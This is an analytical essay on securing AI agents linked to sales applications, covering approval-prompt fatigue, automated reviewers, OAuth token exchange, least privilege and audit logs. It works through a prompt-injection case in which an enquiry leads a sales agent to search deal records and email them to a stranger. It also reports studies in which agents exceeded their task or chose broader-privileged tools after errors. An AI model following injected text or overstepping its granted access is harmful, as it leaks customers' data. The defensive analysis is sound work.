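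Most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

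### How carefully people review repeated prompts

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its programming agent, Claude Code, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, also a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

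Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated reviewer the default, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) supports this explanation with interviews and a survey in which software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

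Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half the requests they saw were unsafe, and they knew their job was to review them. A sales manager who sees one malicious request among hundreds of ordinary ones is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

Letting users set their own permission rules doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. People who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action blocked 39.6%, largely because they chose "ask" for 81% of their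 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The excessive action that people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The assistant also exceeded its task with no attacker involved. But the result suggests that a rule protects people mainly when it settles in advance whether an action is allowed, as the ban on publishing does in the sales agent's policy.

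### Approval or autonomy

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Software refuses the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The sales agent's policy lets it add notes without approval because staff can delete them. An email can't be recalled, so the manager approves the first one to a new address. The agent may not change a partner's bank details, because such changes are rare and mistakes are expensive.

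The argument for more autonomy is that an agent that keeps stopping for confirmation is of little use. Salesforce recommended human confirmation as protection against PipeLeak, and Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that this amounts to "a human clicking through the agent's actions", according to a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app. Anthropic's test suggests that many of these confirmations achieve little.

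Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code have moved towards watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That suits programming, where the previous version of a file is usually available. It would not help a sales manager who notices the agent's email a minute after it was sent.

An automated reviewer can replace many approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return. An instruction in a web page or an enquiry therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. If the manager asked for notes and the agent tries to email opportunities to a stranger, the reviewer can detect the mismatch without reading the enquiry.

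The same design limits what the reviewer can judge. In the ACME scenario, a reviewer without access to the Salesforce note couldn't detect that the address came from it, but checking the address against a list of confirmed recipients would stop the message. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, most often because it treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

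In an independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer helps. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

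*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can't control. A fixed policy partly avoids that choice by deciding the clear cases without a person or a model. People are worth interrupting when they have information the software lacks, such as whether a buyer has changed jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

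### Who should supply the checks

According to an article on longform.social, Salesforce accepted that PipeLeak involved prompt injection but called the exfiltration method "configuration-specific" because customers could have turned on human confirmation. Critics said this response undermined the agent's autonomy, TechTarget reports.

Salesforce was right that a setting existed, but customers had to change it to avoid the unsafe behaviour until Salesforce made confirmation the default for agent emails. Salesforce could also supply a default cap on records or restriction on recipients, either of which would have limited the theft without interrupting anyone.

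In cloud computing, providers secure their own systems and customers secure what they put in them, although SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) recalls that early customers often thought the provider did both. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI platforms: vendors would enforce permissions and provide safe interfaces, while customers would vet integrations and set policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) spreads responsibility more widely, across model developers, companies that deploy agents, hosts, toolmakers and users. With so many parties, each can assume that another has made the check. The *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, warns of significant gaps in accountability.

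For the sales agent, responsibility for the checks can be divided according to what each party knows. Salesforce can limit how many records an agent reads, and HubSpot can let customers connect an agent without giving it tools for publishing. Neither knows that the manager wanted only notes. The company using the agent knows which recipients and edits are acceptable, so it has to specify them. The software that runs the agent handles the calls to all three applications, so its maker is best placed to enforce limits that apply across them.

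The makers of toolkits such as LangChain can't write a sales company's policy, but they could make their toolkits refuse by default to run a consequential tool that has no policy. That would make the toolkits harder to set up, which may be why the three that Mellafe Zuvic examined leave the check to the builder.

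## What credentials can and cannot prove

Per-call checks run in the agent's own software. Kolhe would build more of the protection into the credentials, so that every application could verify what an agent may do. His main evidence is the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025, in which thieves stole an agent's tokens. Token theft is a different failure from injection, and credentials are much better at preventing theft.

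### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, run by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies use to sort potential customers. Hundreds of companies had connected it to Salesforce, so Salesloft held tokens for all of them. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

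*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to query the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers. They counted the accounts, opportunities, users and support cases, and exported records in bulk, using one query with a limit of 10,000 cases. They then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine.

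Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft indicated at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens.

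Kolhe writes that the breach exposed more than 700 companies. Google was more cautious, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was among those affected. According to Kolhe, it learned of the breach only on 23 August, and its exposed data included 104 API tokens, which are credentials for programs.

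The thieves sent their requests from their own machines, which left traces. Google published the network addresses and program names they used so that customers could search their logs for matches. An injected request leaves no such trace, because the authorized agent sends it from its usual address.

Stronger credentials also affect the two attacks differently. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes tokens tied to a secret cryptographic key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. This would stop many thefts, although intruders who had also copied the keys from Salesloft would still have got in. It would not stop injections, because the sales manager's agent has both the token and the key.

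### A token that names the agent

Salesforce logs the agent's calls under the manager's name. A delegated token identifies the user and the agent separately. It is usually a JSON Web Token, a set of named fields with a digital signature. Changing any field invalidates the signature, so a server can rely on what the token contains. For the running example, the main fields might be:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
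|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The sales manager |
| Actor | The program acting for the user | The sales agent |
| Audience | The server that should accept the token | Salesforce |
| Scope | The permitted kinds of operation | Read records |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | In ten minutes |

Software can obtain such a token through token exchange, a standard procedure defined in RFC 8693. The software sends an authorization server a token that identifies the manager and, if required, another that identifies the agent. It also specifies the destination server and the scopes it needs. The authorization server checks the request and issues a new token for that destination.

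The new token can grant fewer permissions than the old one. If the manager is allowed to read and edit records, the software can ask for a token that only permits reading.

When a token names the agent as the actor, an application can also give the agent fewer permissions than its user. Salesforce could let a manager see deal amounts but refuse the same query from the manager's agent. This would leave the manager's own work unaffected, whereas reducing the manager's permissions would restrict both.

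### Crossing between trust domains

Token exchange is simplest when one authority manages everything, which is not the case for HubSpot, Salesforce and Gong. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, define a way to carry the user's identity and permissions from one trust domain to another. Suppose Salesforce supported this method, and the manager signed in through the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The exchange would run as follows:

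1. The agent's software finds the address of Salesforce's authorization server.
2. It sends the manager's token to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to Salesforce.
3. The identity provider checks its own policy and returns a signed grant.
4. The software presents the grant to Salesforce's authorization server.
5. Salesforce's server verifies the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
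6. The agent uses that token to call Salesforce.

The grant can be very short-lived, lasting 60 seconds in the specification's example. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the receiving side against issuing refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens. A refresh token could let the agent keep accessing Salesforce after the manager had logged out.

A grant can carry limits as well as identities. In one example, a bank sends a payment company a customer's transaction limit of $10,000 but leaves out the account type, which the payment company doesn't need. The specification doesn't define how to write such a limit, so the two sides have to agree on what it means and enforce it in the same way. A company that sent Salesforce a rule about deal amounts, for instance, would still need Salesforce to understand the rule.

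Cross App Access is a version of identity chaining for applications that already use the same identity provider for sign-in. The identity provider issues every grant, so an administrator can see which applications the agent uses and refuse new grants from one place. Without Cross App Access, the manager connects the agent to Salesforce directly and the identity provider has no record of the connection. A grant for Salesforce also can't be reused at HubSpot. The user no longer has to approve each connection. McGuinness, one of the three people writing the draft, describes a single login followed by access to other services without a consent screen.

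The draft is weakest at establishing which agent is acting, the part of delegation that matters most for agents. The field that names the actor is optional, and Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for checking an agent's identity to future extensions. They warn that a program could combine a real user's token with an unrelated agent's token to obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. Until such rules exist, two companies could both use Cross App Access and still disagree about which agent made a request.

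Neither specification was a finished standard in late October 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had approved identity chaining, and it was waiting to be edited. According to the IETF's ballot text, identity chaining has many implementations, including one in the identity software Keycloak. Cross App Access was still a working group draft, last updated in May and due to expire on 22 November unless renewed.

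Software companies have begun adopting Cross App Access before the final text is out. Nango, which sells integration software, reports that MCP added support on 18 June 2026 and that Cross App Access already runs in Claude and the code editor VS Code. Okta includes it in its main sign-in plans. But WorkOS, another identity company, points out that each application an agent wants to reach must still accept the grants and issue its own tokens. The company in the running example would need Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong all to do so before it could manage the three connections in one place.

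### What MCP means by a confused deputy

The July 2026 revision of MCP made its authorization rules stricter. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the revision as a response to earlier problems, including "confused-deputy failures". Hardy uses the same name, but the attack that MCP addresses differs from injection.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that a server connecting an agent to a third-party application may identify itself to that application with one fixed ID, whichever program is using the server. An attacker who steals an authorization code, a temporary code that software exchanges for a token, can then obtain access the user never approved. MCP therefore requires the server to ask for the user's consent separately for each newly registered program.

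MCP also forbids token passthrough. Suppose the agent uses a reporting server that fetches data from Salesforce. The reporting server must not forward the agent's token to Salesforce, and must instead get a separate one from Salesforce's authorization server.

In Kolhe's injection example, the manager approved the agent, nobody stole a code, each token went to the right server, and no server passed its token on. The agent would follow all these rules and still be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The rules also don't cover servers that run as local programs. Model Context Protocol (2025) told developers to have these servers take credentials from the computer's settings instead of following the authorization specification.

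### Kolhe's remedies on the running example

Kolhe wants credentials to provide proof of delegation, limits that stay attached to the token, and coordinated revocation. To achieve this, he recommends Cross App Access and Auth0's Token Vault, both of which his employer, Okta, offers.

Proof of delegation would not stop the theft. Salesforce would receive a signed token correctly showing that the sales agent acts for the sales manager. But the token can't prove that the manager wanted this particular search, because the identity provider signed the token before the agent read the enquiry, and the agent would send the same token with a search the manager had requested.

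Limits that travel with the token are more promising, but the result depends on what they restrict. Kolhe mentions "read-only" and "two-hop max", meaning that authority may pass along at most two steps. Parecki and colleagues' draft also has room for more detailed limits, in a field that can hold structured permissions instead of a simple list of scopes. These are some possible limits and their effects on the attack:

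| Limit | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to Salesforce records | None, because the agent only reads the opportunities |
| At most two hops | None, because the same agent calls each application directly |
| Only this week's leads | Blocks the search for opportunities |
| Email only to colleagues | Blocks the forwarding, if the email service enforces it |
| Only for writing notes on enquiries | None, unless software translates the purpose into permitted calls |

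A limit works only in an application that can enforce it. If another company's email service sends the message, a rule about recipients has no effect in the Salesforce token, because Salesforce never receives the address. The rule has to be in the token for the email service. A rule that allows the agent to read opportunities but not forward them is even harder to enforce, because the email service receives a recipient and some text, with nothing to show that the text came from Salesforce. Enforcing it requires the kind of labels that FIDES keeps in the agent's software.

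Someone also has to choose the limits before the agent reads any outside text. The credential is then one way to deliver a per-call policy, and it will be only as effective as that policy.

In coordinated revocation, when one company cancels a credential, the other applications receive a signal and cut off access too. This takes effect only after someone has noticed the attack. In Kolhe's example, the agent moves the data within seconds, and cancelling its tokens does not retrieve an email that has already been sent. Cancelling the tokens would stop the agent from repeating the theft the next time it read the enquiry. But the enquiry would still be in HubSpot, so staff would have to find and remove it before giving the agent new tokens.

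Even the Drift breach supports coordinated revocation less than Kolhe suggests. He describes 700 trust domains with no shared way to cancel access, but Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every customer's Salesforce tokens on the same day, 20 August. Google reported no use of those tokens after 18 August. Google didn't revoke the email tokens until about 28 August. A shared signal could shorten that kind of delay, but the only email access Google reported was on 9 August. Revoking the email tokens on 20 August would have reduced the risk of further theft but would not have prevented any theft that Google described.

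The three days before Cloudflare heard of the breach may have mattered more, because the thieves were searching the stolen data for credentials and a company can't replace exposed keys until it knows they are exposed. This is a reason to notify companies quickly, which a shared signal could also do.

Kolhe is right that his measures would still improve security. A company that can identify the agent separately can switch it off without locking the manager out. Narrow tokens reduce what any attacker can reach, and signed records of delegation help investigators afterwards. The measures also address the theft of tokens, which thieves used against real companies on a large scale in the Drift incident. But Kolhe is wrong to suggest that the lack of shared proof is the deeper flaw behind his injection example, because the agent would still send the data with that proof in place.

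### Giving the agent less access

Unlike documenting a credential well, withholding it can stop the attack completely. The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. To write notes on the week's enquiries, the agent has to read HubSpot and Gong. If its software gives it tokens for only those two applications, the injected text can still mislead the model, but the agent can't search for opportunities because it has no Salesforce token.

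For this to work, the software has to choose the tokens based on the manager's request, before the agent reads the enquiries. It must also prevent the agent from gaining more access during the task. Under MCP, the agent's software can request missing scopes mid-task, and an injected instruction could trigger one of these requests. The manager would at least see an approval page with an ordinary connection, but Cross App Access doesn't show one, so the identity provider might grant the extra access without anyone noticing, if company policy allowed it.

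A separate token for each task would not help when the task needs Salesforce. A manager who asks the agent to update new leads has to give it access to Salesforce, and only finer limits on records and fields could then keep it out of opportunity records.

An agent given both narrow and broad tools can't be relied on to choose the narrow ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The researchers made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and allowed the model up to five turns. They counted it as a failure if the model used a broader tool before trying all the narrow ones.

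Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates varied widely, including in the two categories closest to sales work:

| Model | Business tasks | Scenarios in which the broader tools exposed unnecessary data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 54.5% |

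The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one limited tool and in another 35 after trying two. Similarly, if a tool that reads single leads times out, a sales agent might use one that exports the whole database.

These rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made the limited tools fail. Some users might also want the agent to try something else after two errors. But these tests involved no attacker, and every broader tool the agent can use is also available to someone who injects text.

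Existing safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. The models' scores for harmful behaviour fell sharply on a separate test, but their unnecessary use of broader tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. Written instructions to prefer limited tools became less effective after errors. Training aimed directly at the problem reduced Qwen3-8B's overall rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still too high to rely on this training. Removing the broader tools reduces the rate to zero.

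Short-lived tokens mainly protect against theft. If the Drift thieves took the tokens while they had access to Salesloft's development platform, those tokens still worked more than five weeks later. A short expiry alone might not have prevented this, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends short-lived access tokens and, for applications that can't store a secret securely, requires a new refresh token after each use. An injection, however, needs the agent's token to be valid for only a few seconds, so even a ten-minute token lasts long enough.

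### Agents that nobody uses

Permissions also last longer than the work they were meant for. Arrakis Security, which sells protection for agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (October 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, because an agent that prepares quarterly reports can be idle for 60 days and still be in use.

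Nineteen percent of the agents had non-expiring keys or tokens embedded in their settings. About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through a web address that did not check who was calling. If a request to that address can also carry text for the agent to read, an outsider could start the agent and give it an instruction without waiting for an employee.

These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, so they may not represent companies in general, and Arrakis benefits if the problem looks common. Arrakis also defined what counted as an exposure, and by its definitions 82% of the agents had at least one. Some of its figures are easy to misread. For example, the 99.4% of agents with sensitive connections that lacked "verified" protection against data loss may include agents at companies whose protection Arrakis could not confirm. The share of agents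 that haven't run for 180 days is simpler to measure, and the remedy does not depend on the exact share. A company can cancel an agent's tokens after a period without use and require the agent's owner to request new ones.

### One task in three logs

After an injection, credentials are most useful as evidence of what the agent did. Suppose the company has added a custom Salesforce tool that sends email, and the agent has used it to forward opportunities. An investigator who has only Salesforce's log can find the search and the email, but not the HubSpot enquiry that caused them. Matching Salesforce's log to HubSpot's by time and user is unreliable if the manager was running several tasks at once.

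A shared trace identifier would solve this. The agent's software would create a new code for each task and attach it to every call, and each application would store it. The combined record might look like this:

| Time | Application | Recorded action | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | HubSpot | Read 12 enquiries | 731 |
| 09:00:06 | Gong | Requested briefs on 12 companies | 731 |
| 09:00:11 | Salesforce | Searched for open opportunities | 731 |
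| 09:00:15 | Salesforce | Sent an email to a new outside address | 731 |

The investigator could now see that the task began by reading enquiries and ended by emailing a stranger, and would have only 12 enquiries to check instead of everything in HubSpot. After finding the malicious one, the investigator could use HubSpot's log to find every other task that had read it, then use those tasks' identifiers to trace anything else the agent had sent or changed.

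The sequence would still not prove that the enquiry caused the search. To prove that, the agent's software would have to keep the manager's request and the text the model had read, and those records would be another store of private data to protect. The software, not the model, has to create the identifier, because injected text could otherwise make the model reuse one from a harmless task.

The standards cover only part of this. Potaroo's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a proposal for transaction tokens, which preserve information about a request as it passes between services. They do this only within a single trust domain. Identity chaining can carry a record of which servers handled a request earlier, but the specification makes this optional. With Cross App Access, the identity provider could record that the agent obtained grants for HubSpot, Gong and Salesforce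 within the same minute. It would have no record of the calls the agent then made, so the three vendors would still have to store the task's identifier and let the customer search for it.
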